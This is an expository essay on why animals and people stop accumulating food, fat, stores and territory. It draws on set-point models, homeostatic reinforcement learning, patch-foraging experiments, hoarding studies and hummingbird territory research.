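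The effect of abundant food on reserves is less clear. Lima's birds grew fatter when food was plentiful, but Higginson and colleagues note that the best reserve can rise or fall, depending on the details of the food supply. An animal needs less of a reserve when it can count on its next meal, but it can also build one at less risk when it finds food quickly.

### One set point or two intervention points

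A set point is a level that an animal acts to restore, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In the simplest model of body weight, the brain compares the body's fat with a single set point. The animal eats more or uses less energy when its fat is below that point, and does the reverse when its fat is above it.

Animals resist gaining weight in some conditions. According to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, animals that researchers overfeed through a tube voluntarily eat less, and keep doing so after the overfeeding ends until their weight is back to normal. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

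The biologist John Speakman thinks the body regulates fat with two intervention points rather than a single set point. Below the lower point, the body strongly resists losing more fat, and above the upper one, it resists gaining more. Between them is a "zone of indifference", where the amount of fat depends on the surroundings. Speakman and Elmquist point out that Americans gain about 0.3 to 0.5 kg on average over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards. A body with a single set point would have lost the extra weight. The body also responds unevenly to leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. A fall in leptin makes people and mice very hungry, but extra leptin reduces their eating only modestly unless they lacked it to begin with.

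Speakman and Elmquist argue on evolutionary grounds that an animal gains little from controlling its weight precisely. Over a wide middle range, its risk of starvation falls as it gets fatter, but its risk of predation rises by roughly the same amount. The invented bird's chance of dying changes by only half a percentage point between four and six days of fat.

They then use the two points to explain obesity. The lower point protects against starvation, particularly when illness stops someone from eating, and the upper point protects against predators. Our ancestors became much safer from predators around two million years ago, as they began to use fire and weapons and to live in larger groups. From then on, mutations that raised the upper point did little harm, so it drifted upwards, further in some people than in others.

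Higginson and colleagues object that an animal should never be indifferent to its reserves, because its current reserves affect its future risks. But they find two thresholds in reserves when switching between resting and foraging is dangerous, as when an animal has to cross open ground to feed. An animal between the thresholds carries on with whatever it was doing. Two animals of the same weight may therefore behave differently, one foraging and the other resting, which could look like indifference to an observer.

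In their model, both thresholds depend on both dangers. When predators become rarer, both thresholds rise, so everyone should get fatter by about the same amount and the thinnest people should be fatter than their ancestors. But Speakman's account requires the upper threshold to drift alone. Speakman and Elmquist reply that the thresholds move together only because of the model's assumptions, and that they can move independently.

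Observations of people don't settle the matter. Adults often gain around 10 kg during midlife. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes this as remarkably accurate regulation, because the gain reflects an error of only about 0.2% in all the energy they eat. Speakman and Elmquist take such gradual gain as a sign that nothing is resisting it. Higginson and colleagues admit that their model doesn't fit people neatly either. The animals in the model all follow the same rule and differ in weight only through luck, whereas people tend to keep their own weights for years. According to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, no one knows how an upper limit would work in the body.

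In both accounts, the upper limit exists because fat was once a disadvantage. Speakman argues that the limit decayed in many people when the disadvantage went away, while Higginson and colleagues argue that it shifted upwards and was never very strong. Either way, a limit of this kind lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, though evolution may take a very long time to catch up when they change.

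### How a cost becomes a feeling of having had enough

Natural selection favours great tits whose hunger fades at about the right weight, even though the birds don't calculate their chance of meeting a sparrowhawk. Satiation in this sense is a low-effort substitute for working out the benefits and drawbacks of another meal.

Pleasure seems to depend on the body's needs in people as well. In the early 1970s, the physiologist Michel Cabanac found that hungry volunteers enjoyed a sweet taste but came to dislike it after taking in a large amount of sugar. The taste was the same, so their internal state must have changed how they responded to it.

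Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It combines set points with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to repeat actions that bring reward. The model derives reward from the state of the body, whereas standard reinforcement learning takes reward as given.

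Let h₁, h₂ and so on be internal quantities such as blood sugar and temperature, and let h₁*, h₂* and so on be their set points. The animal's "drive" measures how far it is from where it should be:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m control the shape of the curve, and Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. The reward from an action is the fall in drive that it produces:

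reward = D before − D after.

Suppose an animal has a single need, with a set point of 10 and reserves of 4, and each meal adds 2 units. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance between the animal's reserves and the set point.

| Meal | Reserves | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to 6 | 36 to 16 | 20 |
| Second | 6 to 8 | 16 to 4 | 12 |
| Third | 8 to 10 | 4 to 0 | 4 |
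| Fourth | 10 to 12 | 0 to 4 | −4 |

The meals are identical, but each brings less reward than the one before, and the fourth brings negative reward. An agent that maximises this reward stops eating even when it has nothing better to do.

Other needs also affect the value of a meal. Suppose the animal has reserves of 8, one meal short of its set point, but is also thirsty, 6 units short of its set point for water. Its drive is √(2⁴ + 6⁴), or about 36.22, and the meal lowers it to 36. The reward is only 0.22, compared with 4 for an animal that isn't thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin mention real examples, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. An animal may therefore turn down food because another need is more urgent, and want it an hour later.

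Such an agent won't starve itself on purpose to enjoy eating again if it cares more about the near future than the distant future. It loses 36 units of reward going from the set point down to 4 and gains 36 eating its way back, but the loss comes first, so it outweighs the gain. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that an agent that discounts the future in this way gets the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to its set points.

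The model also explains why different signals start and end a drinking bout. In an earlier experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs. Yet they stopped pecking after the same total amount of water, however much of it had bypassed the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste gives an instant estimate of how much good the water will do, while the water itself eventually satisfies the need. That estimate can mislead an animal. Saccharin, for instance, tastes like food but contains no energy, and foods that taste more nourishing than they are could lead animals to eat too much.

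They tested the model mainly by showing that it reproduces behaviour already known from experiments, and chose the range of n and m partly so that it would. This result is better evidence that a satiable learner is possible than that animal brains use this formula. Other researchers have since applied the model to the brain's response to salt in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*.

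The formula is also symmetrical, so being 2 units over the set point is as bad as being 2 units under. The models of starvation and predation suggest that evolution would have made it lopsided. If overshooting did our ancestors less harm than undershooting, fullness should feel weaker than hunger and be easier to ignore. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets n, m and the set points, which would allow for this asymmetry.

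Even an animal that can be fully satisfied may gather a great deal. In one experiment, researchers gave animals daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and always gave the same signal first. Over eight days, the animals learned to warm themselves when they noticed the signal, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, they became too warm. Animals can thus learn to act on a need before it arises. An animal that expects a hard winter may collect food long after it is full, and its set point for blood sugar doesn't obviously limit how much it collects. Stored food doesn't slow an animal's escape as fat does, so something else must limit a hoard, such as theft, rot or the work of collecting it.

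Satiation thus overlaps with the other limits on accumulation. The bird feels full when it does partly because eating more put its ancestors in greater danger from predators. The feeling now restrains the bird even when no hawk is near. If an experimenter removed the danger for an afternoon and the bird ate no more than usual, that would show that the bird didn't want more food, but it wouldn't rule out predation as a reason why.

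### When having more than others is what counts

Economists use the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how much other people have. First place in a race is one example. Another is having the tallest house on a street, since nobody gains if every house gets a storey taller. Body fat is different, because how much you should carry doesn't depend on how much your neighbour has.

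Two herders might want to marry into the same family, which will choose whoever has more cattle. The marriage is worth 20 units of effort to each of them, and each extra cow takes 1 unit to get. One herder has 49 cows and the other has 50. Two more cows would put the first herder ahead, so he spends 2 units to gain 20. The second herder then has the same reason to get two more, and so on. Eventually each has spent more than the marriage is worth, but two more cows still seem worthwhile because neither can get back the effort already spent.

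Neither herder wants cattle without limit. At any moment, the first herder wants 51 cows and has no use for a fifty-second, but his stopping point rises whenever his rival's herd grows. The contest ends only when one of them runs out of cows to buy, or when both see where it is going and reach an agreement. The hiders in OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek also gathered more only when their rivals gave them a reason to.

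Rivalry can matter even for food. Speakman and Elmquist argue that the people who survive famines are those who can dominate whatever food is available, rather than those who were fattest at the start. Food rarely disappears completely in a famine, and most of the people who die are children under five or adults over forty. If this is right, high social rank protects a person better than a large reserve of fat. Rank is positional, because not everybody can have first access to food. Higginson and colleagues cite several studies of birds in which how much fat an individual carries depends on its social rank.

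Mates are the other main thing animals compete for. Pregnancy and nursing limit how many young a female mammal can have, but a male can have many more if he keeps other males away. Because his success depends directly on beating them, natural selection can favor strength or rank far beyond what he needs to survive.

In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined the results of earlier studies and found that men of higher status had greater reproductive success on average. The association was about as strong among foragers as among farmers and herders, so it doesn't seem to depend on owning land or livestock. This makes it plausible that people evolved to want status, but it doesn't establish how much status they want, because the benefit could level off near the top even if the average association is positive.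 Some of the association may also exist because having many children and in-laws raises a man's status.

Cody Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, looked more closely at the richest men, using data on individuals from 29 populations. Richer men could often marry more wives, but each additional wife added less to a man's reproductive success than the one before, probably partly because he had to divide his time and property among more households. Very rich men therefore had fewer wives than their share of the wealth would suggest.

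So even the competition for mates has diminishing returns. But the benefit only levels off, whereas the bird's starts to fall after the fifth day of fat. A rich man has less reason to compete for each additional wife, but having her doesn't make him worse off, and a rival's gains may give him a new reason to compete. Natural selection could therefore have given people a feeling of fullness for food without giving them anything similar for rank.

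## Experiments on when animals and people leave a food source

The marginal value theorem predicts that foragers will stay longer in each patch when it takes longer to get to the next one. This is fairly easy to test, because an experimenter can lengthen the journey between patches. The zoologist Richard Cowie did this with great tits in the 1970s. He hid pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees and covered the pots with lids. When the lids were hard to remove, it took the birds longer to get into a new patch, and they stayed longer in each one, as predicted.

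### Longer journeys and better alternatives

Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, gave eight rats a choice between pressing a lever for sugar water and poking their noses into a hole to move on. Each press delivered 8 microlitres less than the one before. If a rat moved on, the lever retracted, and after a delay another lever appeared with a full supply. The rats took about two more drinks per lever when the delay was 30 seconds than when it was 10 seconds. They also stayed longer at levers that started out richer, and left sooner when the supply shrank faster.

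A long journey might discourage a rat from leaving a patch simply because waiting is unpleasant, so a cleaner test of opportunity cost keeps the journey and the current patch the same and changes only what is available elsewhere. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, using a video game in which 34 adults steered an astronaut around four areas, each with five boxes of coins. In order, the boxes held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins in a rich area, and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a poor area. Reaching another box took about 3.4 seconds in the same area and 6.1 seconds in a new one.

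In some rounds all four areas were rich, while in others two were rich and two were poor. Players who started in a rich area opened more of its boxes when some of the other areas were poor. They knew which kind of round they were in, so they apparently considered what they would give up by staying.

Players had either 25 or 50 seconds of foraging time per round. With 25 seconds, they moved faster, opened fewer boxes in the first area and collected more coins per box, since they didn't have time for the poorer boxes.

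Being able to choose where to go next also makes leaving more attractive. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021) used sites that refilled at different speeds. When people could choose their next site, they left each site at a higher yield than when they had no choice, and they earned more overall.

Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. In *Nahua mushroom gatherers use area-restricted search strategies* (Pacheco-Cobos, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2019), two researchers followed gatherers through a national park in Mexico on 34 trips totalling 141.5 hours. They recorded each gatherer's position every 30 seconds and marked 1,485 finds. After finding mushrooms, gatherers slowed down and turned more often. If they found nothing else, they sped up and walked straighter 3 to 6.5 minutes after the last find. The researchers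 used this change to estimate when gatherers had given up on a patch, without mapping the patches.

To work out when they should have given up, suppose a gatherer has searched for x half-minute steps since the last find. Counting the step with the find, the recent rate is 1/(x + 1) finds per step. The average over all trips was 0.09, so the gatherer should move on when

1/(x + 1) = 0.09,

which gives x ≈ 10, or about five minutes. Success varied a lot between trips, so Pacheco-Cobos and colleagues put the prediction at 8 to 21 steps, or 4 to 10.5 minutes. The observed times overlap with this range, but the range is wide enough that a gatherer could be several minutes off and still appear to follow the theorem. Still, these were experienced people doing paid work (a typical haul would sell for about $11), and they showed no sign of staying too long.

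### Too late, and sometimes too early

Foragers in laboratory experiments usually stay too long. When Kane and colleagues varied the travel time, their rats took an average of 3.4 more drinks per patch than was optimal under the theorem. The excess was about two drinks when they varied how fast the patches ran down.

This sounds like a serious mistake, but it needn't cost much. In one version of the second experiment, the first drink was 90 microlitres, each later drink was 8 microlitres smaller, and both a drink and a journey took 12 seconds. A rat that takes n drinks per patch therefore gets, in microlitres per second,

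(94n − 4n²) / [12(n + 1)].

Leaving after four drinks gives the highest average, 5.2. Leaving after six gives 5.0, and leaving after two gives 4.8. Leaving two drinks late therefore lowers the average by about 4%, compared with about 8% for leaving two drinks early. A forager that is unsure when to leave does better to risk leaving too late than too early, and Simonelli and colleagues mention this asymmetry as one of the explanations proposed for overstaying.

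Some people overstay by enough to lose money. Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, designed similar tasks for people and gerbils. The 42 people in the analysis searched a screen of coloured shapes for targets, such as blue circles, each of which could earn them a cent. The 18 gerbils poked their noses into two food spouts. In both tasks, the chance of a reward started at 100%, 75% or 50%, with no signal to show which, and then fell exponentially.

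The researchers split the people into a slower half and a faster half. The slower half waited about 10 seconds after their last find before moving on, although they averaged one find every 6 seconds over the whole session. The faster half waited about 4 seconds and earned more. Everyone had been told beforehand that trying to find every target would be a bad strategy.

The gerbils tended to leave slightly early, if anything. This doesn't show that gerbils are better foragers than people, because the gerbils had trained intensively and the people had only a short practice. The gerbils' patches also ran down with every poke, while the people's ran down only when they found something.

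The best evidence of animals leaving too early comes from a much larger experiment, *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (Gancarz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). It tested 1,794 thirsty rats with delays between patches of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 seconds. The first drink in a patch was 150 microlitres, each later drink was 20% smaller than the one before, and drinks came at least four seconds apart. With a six-second delay, leaving after one drink gives 150/6 = 25 microlitres per second, after two 270/10 = 27, and after three 366/14 ≈ 26, so a rat gets the most water per second by leaving after two drinks.

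The rats stayed longer as the delay grew, but not by enough. They overstayed at short delays, whether judged by the time they spent in each patch or by the size of the drink they turned down. Judged by time, they were about right at 12 seconds and left too early at longer delays, whereas the drink they turned down puts them closer to the best choice at longer delays. The early leaving is therefore less certain than the overstaying. It would also have lost them little water. With a 24-second delay, five drinks per patch is best, but a rat that took only four would get only about 2% less water per second.

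Within the same session, players in the astronaut game left rich areas too early and poor ones too late, compared with a simulated player that knew the rules perfectly. Simonelli and colleagues describe this as avoiding extremes. The simulated player sometimes emptied a rich area or left a poor one after a single box, and people were reluctant to do either.

### Why foragers overstay

Rats might overstay because they dislike leaving, don't find a drink twice as large twice as good, underestimate the wait after each drink, or prefer immediate rewards. Kane and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two changes that don't affect the theorem's prediction. In one experiment they doubled every drink and every delay, and in another they moved three seconds of waiting from after each drink to before it.

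| Explanation | If drinks and delays double | If some of the wait comes before the drink |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of leaving | No change | No change |
| Larger drinks seem less than proportionally better | Rats stay longer | No change |
| Rats underestimate the wait after a drink | Rats stay longer | Rats leave earlier |
| Preference for immediate reward | Rats stay longer | Rats leave earlier |
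| Result | Rats took 1.9 more drinks | Rats took 2.3 fewer drinks |

Neither of the first two explanations alone can account for the last column. To distinguish between the other two, Kane and colleagues lengthened the wait after each drink for eight other rats. The rats left earlier, as they should, and didn't overstay significantly more than before. The researchers took this as evidence that rats don't underestimate the wait. But they had expected a preference for immediate reward to increase overstaying in this test, so the result doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

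Their case for a preference for immediate reward rests more on which mathematical model fitted the rats' choices best. In the winning model, a reward that arrives after t seconds has the value

[ωe^(−βt) + (1 − ω)e^(−δt)] × its full value,

where β and δ are a fast and a slow rate of discounting and ω is the weight on the first. Suppose ω is 0.5, β is 0.3 and δ is 0.01. A drink ten seconds away is then worth 48% of its full value, and one twenty seconds away is worth 41%. The first ten seconds of waiting matter far more than the next ten. Another small drink here can therefore seem better than a large one after a journey, even if the rat would get more water by moving on.

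Impatience explains the larger experiment less well. The rats overstayed most when the delay was zero, even though switching would have given them a full-sized drink at once. An impatient rat should have switched every time. Gancarz and colleagues suggest that the effort of switching may have deterred the rats, which is a kind of dislike of leaving. They also suggest that the drinks may have come so close together that the rats didn't notice the four-second wait between them until the drinks had become much smaller.

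Overstaying can also be a sensible response to not knowing what lies elsewhere. The theorem assumes that a forager knows the average yield of its habitat, but a newcomer has to learn it. Harhen and Bornstein (2022), in *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity*, had people dig for gems on planets that ran out quickly, slowly or at a middling rate, without telling them that the planets differed. In their model, a person compares the expected yield of the next dig with

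γ × (average gems per second so far) × (seconds per dig),

where γ is a discount that becomes heavier as the person becomes less certain of having understood the environment. If the average works out at 40 gems per dig, somebody with a γ of 1 leaves when the next dig should yield less than 40. Somebody with a γ of 0.75 waits until it should yield less than 30.

The 116 people analysed overstayed less in the last two rounds than in the first two, as expected if they were learning. They overstayed on the poor and middling planets, but not significantly on the rich ones. *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (2023) develops the argument, showing that overstaying can emerge from rational learning. Players of the astronaut game also opened fewer boxes in the first area as they gained experience.

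Beliefs about the environment can also make people leave too early. Harhen, Budiono and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood*, gave a similar game to 252 people aged 8 to 25. The younger participants left planets sooner, apparently because they treated all the planets as one kind and so expected rich planets to run out faster than they did. In the model, the age difference comes from what participants expected to find rather than from how many gems they wanted.

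Learning and impatience probably both play a part. A fixed preference for immediate reward doesn't explain why people improve with practice. The eight rats had five days of training in each condition before the test and still responded to whether the wait came before or after the drink, so uncertainty about the environment is a less natural explanation for their behavior. Rats may also care about more than food. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* lists predators, energy and the chance to learn about the surroundings among the things a forager normally has to consider.

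Some of the variation in when foragers leave may be random. The same forager often leaves at different times in identical circumstances. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) found in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* that a model with some randomness in each decision could explain this in two groups of people and in Kane's rats. A single early departure is therefore weak evidence about what an animal wants.

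### Leaving a patch and giving up gathering

These experiments are good evidence that gathering responds to opportunity cost. They are much weaker evidence on whether animals and people would gather without limit, because they nearly always left one patch for another, as an insatiable forager would also do.

The experiments also limited how much a subject could accumulate. Sessions in the large rat experiment ended after ten minutes or 5 millilitres of water, whichever came first. With a 24-second delay, a rat that made the best choices would have reached 5 millilitres in under seven minutes, so greater efficiency could only have ended the session sooner. The rats also got half an hour of free access to water after most sessions. Harhen and Bornstein's players received $6 plus a bonus of at most $4. The astronaut's coin count went back to zero after every round.

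The gains in these experiments also didn't make further gains easier. A rat couldn't use its sugar water to get a better lever, and a player couldn't spend coins on a faster astronaut. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about gathering as an instrumental goal.

The gerbils showed hints of satiation. They started each session hungry, and in the second half they travelled more slowly between spouts and paused longer between pokes, perhaps because they spent more time on activities such as grooming. Yet their leaving times moved slightly closer to the theorem's optimum. Güldener and colleagues concluded that the animals kept trying to leave at the right moment even as their motivation faded. Satiation may therefore affect how hard an animal works rather than when it leaves a patch, and an experimenter who measured only leaving times could miss it.

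The mushroom gatherers went home after about four hours on average. Their giving-up times explain why they left one part of the forest for another, but not why they ended the trip. They may have been tired, or had enough to carry or sell. They also had a reason to leave some mushrooms for later, since they usually alternated between sites to let the mushrooms grow back.

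## How much stored food and territory animals hold

The rats and people in the patch experiments could not build up a stock, but many wild animals do. Storing food is the clearest case of animals gathering something for later use, because a squirrel that buries a nut spends effort and gets nothing from it that day. Researchers can also test for satiation by checking whether an animal gathers less as its stock grows.

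Larder hoarders, such as honeybees and hamsters, store their food in one place they can defend. Scatter hoarders, such as chickadees, hide each seed or small group of seeds in a different spot and leave it unguarded. According to *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*, theft hurts scatter hoarders more than larder hoarders.

### Why storing pays when others steal

Thieves can take much of the food that animals store. In *Incomplete recovery of seeds from scatterhoards by granivorous rodents*, kangaroo rats robbed 108 of 210 artificial caches in one night. In other experiments on birds and mammals, between 50% and 80% of the food in artificial caches disappeared. Unlike these caches, a real one has an owner who may retrieve the food before thieves do.

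In 1978 the zoologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs concluded that storing food is worthwhile despite theft only if the animal that hid the food is more likely than others to recover it. Suppose the ten birds in a flock each hide 100 seeds, and each bird uses as much energy hiding them as 10 seeds provide. Forty of each bird's seeds rot, sprout or stay lost, and the flock eats the other 60. If no bird remembers where it hid its seeds, each one eats 6 seeds from each of the ten stores. That makes 60 seeds, or 50 after subtracting the energy used to hide them. A bird that stops storing still eats 6 seeds from each of the other nine stores, or 54 in all, and uses no energy on hiding. It does better than the others, so storing should die out, even if the whole flock then goes hungry.

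Now suppose that each bird remembers enough hiding places to eat 24 of its own seeds, while the other nine birds each find 4 of the rest. A bird that stores still ends up with 50 seeds, but one that stops gets 36. A bird gains by storing here as long as it recovers more than 10 of its own seeds, because it can steal from the others whether or not it stores any.

Biologists often assume that this advantage comes from memory. For instance, *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* describes the benefits of storing as depending on remembering where the food is. But Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, modelled storing in group-living birds like tits and chickadees and found that it could spread without any special means of finding the food again. In the invented flock, storing would spread if a bird lost less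 than 6 seeds by doing it.

Dominant birds can store less food because they can steal from subordinates. A model of flocks with a pecking order predicts that dominant birds will spend more time stealing if they didn't expect a bad winter when they were storing food. It also predicts that they will store almost as much as subordinates in harsh conditions.

### How closely stores match needs

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, lives in the mountains of western North America. In the 1970s, the biologists Stephen Vander Wall and Russell Balda estimated that one bird hides roughly 22,000 to 33,000 pinyon pine seeds in a good autumn, which contain two to three times the energy it needs for the winter. If the bird loses half its seeds to thieves, rot and forgetting, its surplus is between zero and half of what it needs.

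Extra seeds may also help nutcrackers breed, not just survive. *Population-Wide Failure to Breed in the Clark's Nutcracker* reports strong evidence that the birds in one area didn't breed in two of five years, both after autumns with poor crops of whitebark pine cones. Yet the size of the cone crop didn't predict the body condition of the 140 birds examined. Nutcrackers may respond to a shortage by giving up breeding before they lose weight. A store that looks excessive for one adult might therefore be about right for raising young.

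If animals store food according to need, those from harsher places should store more. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* recommends comparing populations of the same species rather than different species, which differ in many other ways. Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado under the same laboratory conditions. The Alaskan birds stored more food, found it more efficiently and did better on tests of spatial memory. The birds had grown up in the wild, so the difference might partly reflect early experience, but it fits the idea that natural selection adjusts storing to the severity of the winter.

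The evidence that food-storing species remember places better than other species is weaker, and *Adding the neuro to cognition* calls the behavioural part of that evidence equivocal.

### Rats that stop at a set weight

In 1980, Marc Fantino and Michel Cabanac reported that rats hoard food in proportion to how far their body weight has fallen below a set point. *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight* describes a later experiment that also varied the effort required. For two hours a day, rats could leave a warm shelter to fetch food that lay 1, 4 or 16 metres away in an alley at −15 °C. They ate the same amount regardless of their weight or the distance, but they carried more food home when they were thinner and less when it was farther away.

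Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rat's set point is 400 g. It carries home 2 g of food for every gram it is underweight when the food is 1 metre away, but only 0.5 g when the food is 16 metres away. At 360 g, the rat hoards 80 g of the near food or 20 g of the far food. At 400 g, it hoards nothing at either distance. Distance therefore affects how much the rat hoards but not the weight at which it stops. The actual experiment also found that distance made no difference to the estimated set point. This is good evidence of satiation, because the rats stopped hoarding even when more food was only a metre away.

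The signal that controls how much rats hoard probably comes from body fat. Cabanac and Gosselin (1996), in *PONDEROSTAT*, measured the fat of three rats after each hoarding session and found that the fatter a rat was, the less it had hoarded. But three rats is a very small sample, and fat and weight usually rise together, so the signal could be weight instead.

A set point can also move. Gosselin and Cabanac (1996), in *EVER HIGHER*, used the same method on growing Zucker rats, a laboratory strain in which many animals become obese, and found that the set point kept rising. Someone who watched such a rat for months could think it insatiable, although on any given day it would stop at a certain weight.

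These rats seem to hoard more to make up for lost weight than to prepare for a future shortage. A rat that stops hoarding once it is fat enough may have no stored food when winter comes.

### Hamsters and squirrels that store far ahead

Golden hamsters appear to have some kind of stop signal that depends on how much food they have already stored. For *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster*, Phillips, Robinson and Davey limited the time that hamsters had access to food. The animals didn't eat more at each meal, but they took more home. Those that could keep their hoards stayed about as heavy as hamsters with constant access to food, while those whose hoards were taken by the experimenters quickly lost weight. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly emptied or refilled the hoards, and this seemed to affect how much the hamsters stored even when their weight hadn't changed.

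Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013) report in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* that hungry hamsters reliably hoard more food instead of eating more, whereas hungry rats and mice usually eat more. The rats in the cold alley didn't fit this pattern, perhaps because they had so little time to eat. Like hamsters, people who have gone without food don't typically overeat, but they do buy more groceries.

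The common hamster of Europe stores much more food than it could eat in a few weeks. It needs 2 to 5 kg for its months underground, according to Zoo Leipzig's *Common hamster*. Siutz and Millesi (2017), in *Torpor patterns in common hamsters with and without access to food stores*, tested how such a store affects females weighing only about 210 g. One group received 2 kg of pellets in late December and could store them all. The other received 20 g a day, and the researchers removed any leftovers the next day. Both groups had access to about the same amount of food over the 107-day experiment, but only the first had a reserve.

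No hamster finished the 2 kg, so part of it was surplus in the laboratory. But 11 of the 12 hamsters without a reserve went into deep torpor, compared with 4 of the 9 with one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In deep torpor, an animal's temperature drops and it uses very little energy. Both groups gained more than a fifth of their body weight, so the hamsters without a reserve weren't starving. They were apparently saving energy because they had no reserve. Torpor may weaken the immune system and impair memory, so a hamster can benefit from a store larger than it needs to survive.

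North American red squirrels have even more reason to store far ahead. *Seasonal, spatial, and maternal effects on gut microbiome in wild red squirrels* explains that white spruce trees produce an enormous crop of cones in some years and few or none in others. The squirrels keep their cones in a larder at the centre of their territory, and some larders hold several years' supply. If each new crop has an even chance of failing, the chance that a squirrel will need its stored cones is a half for the second winter, a quarter for the third and an eighth for the fourth. Each extra year's supply therefore brings half the benefit of the one before, but when cones are plentiful, gathering them takes so little work that even the fourth year's supply may be worthwhile. The large stores are probably insurance, although counting the cones in a larder can't rule out that squirrels keep gathering for as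 long as there are cones.

Eurasian red squirrels hide their food in scattered caches. *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* cites evidence that animals keep hoarding even in years when seeds are plentiful. It also found that the density of the squirrels' caches stayed high and stable once food passed a certain level. The study treats this as satiation, but the squirrels might have run out of time or started hiding seeds over a wider area.

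### Honeybees and empty comb

Honeybees control their stores of pollen and honey in different ways. Colonies feed pollen to their larvae and keep a modest stock of it. When researchers gave some colonies large pollen stores and others small ones, the colonies with small stores collected pollen 54% faster, and all the colonies returned to their earlier levels within 16 days. The colony as a whole seems to keep its pollen near a set point.

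By contrast, Ohlinger, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Dance-communicated distances support nectar foraging as a supply-driven system*, describe the collection of nectar, which bees make into honey, as limited only by what the flowers provide, since colonies keep collecting it when they already have honey. They looked for signs of this in 6,224 waggle dances, which returning bees use to show nestmates how far away a food source is. The dances for nectar indicated an average distance of 717 metres, compared with 629 metres for pollen, as one would expect if colonies always want nectar but only sometimes want pollen.

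But the distances are indirect evidence. Nectar might have been farther away than pollen, and at one of the three sites the difference wasn't significant. Ohlinger and colleagues also fed the colonies sugar solution when flowers were scarce, and they acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether supply is the only limit.

A honeybee colony slows its collecting when it is well supplied. Its foragers take longer to find a nestmate to unload their nectar, and they respond by visiting only the best flowers. A shortage of empty comb may also slow them down, because the bees in the nest have to search for somewhere to put the nectar. In the 1970s, Thomas Rinderer and colleagues found that bees with more empty comb stored more food. Beekeepers can use this effect by adding comb and taking the honey.

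Bees in a hollow tree eventually run out of space, and building comb takes energy because they make wax from the sugar in their honey. Since a full nest stopped them anyway, bees may have been under little selection pressure to evolve a separate feeling of having enough honey. Much of the honey is a reserve for winter, and some of it fuels the swarms that found new colonies. But the bees' response to empty comb suggests that when they stop storing honey depends on the size of the nest as well as on how much the colony will need.

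### How much territory is worth defending

A territory lets an animal control future food without carrying it home. Unlike a buried nut, it takes continual work to keep. A larger territory has longer borders and more intruders for the owner to chase, while the extra food becomes less useful because the owner can eat only so much. In an invented example, a hummingbird gains the following units of energy per day from territories of different sizes.

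| Flowers in territory | Energy from nectar | Cost with many rivals | Profit with many rivals | Cost with few rivals | Profit with few rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| 3,000 | 38 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The bird's appetite stays the same, but the number of flowers it does best with depends on how hard they are to defend. It does best with 2,000 when it has many rivals and 3,000 when it has few, and would do best with at least 4,000 if defence took no effort.

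Real hummingbirds come close to this. Rufous hummingbirds migrate 2,000 miles between the Pacific Northwest and Mexico, and defend patches of flowers where they stop to feed. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes how Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon replaced a bird's usual perch with one attached to a scale, to weigh the bird every time it landed. The birds made their territories larger or smaller by trial and error until they were gaining as much weight per day as possible. When the researchers covered half the flowers with cloth, the owner expanded its territory.

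After about a week, a bird has typically gained 1.2 to 2.3 g on a starting weight of around 3.3 g, and it flies on. During the stop it takes as much food as it usefully can, but once it has enough fuel it abandons the flowers it spent the week fighting for, since it can't use them in Mexico.

Experiments on other animals also suggest that rivals affect territory size. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) cite studies of two reef fish species whose territories shrank when researchers added competitors but didn't respond to changes in the food supply. William Calder found that hummingbird territories in Colorado were larger than usual in 1986, when the birds were rare and nectar was abundant. This is consistent with territories being easier to defend against fewer rivals, though Stanford University's account suggests that males were also trying to improve their chances of finding a mate.

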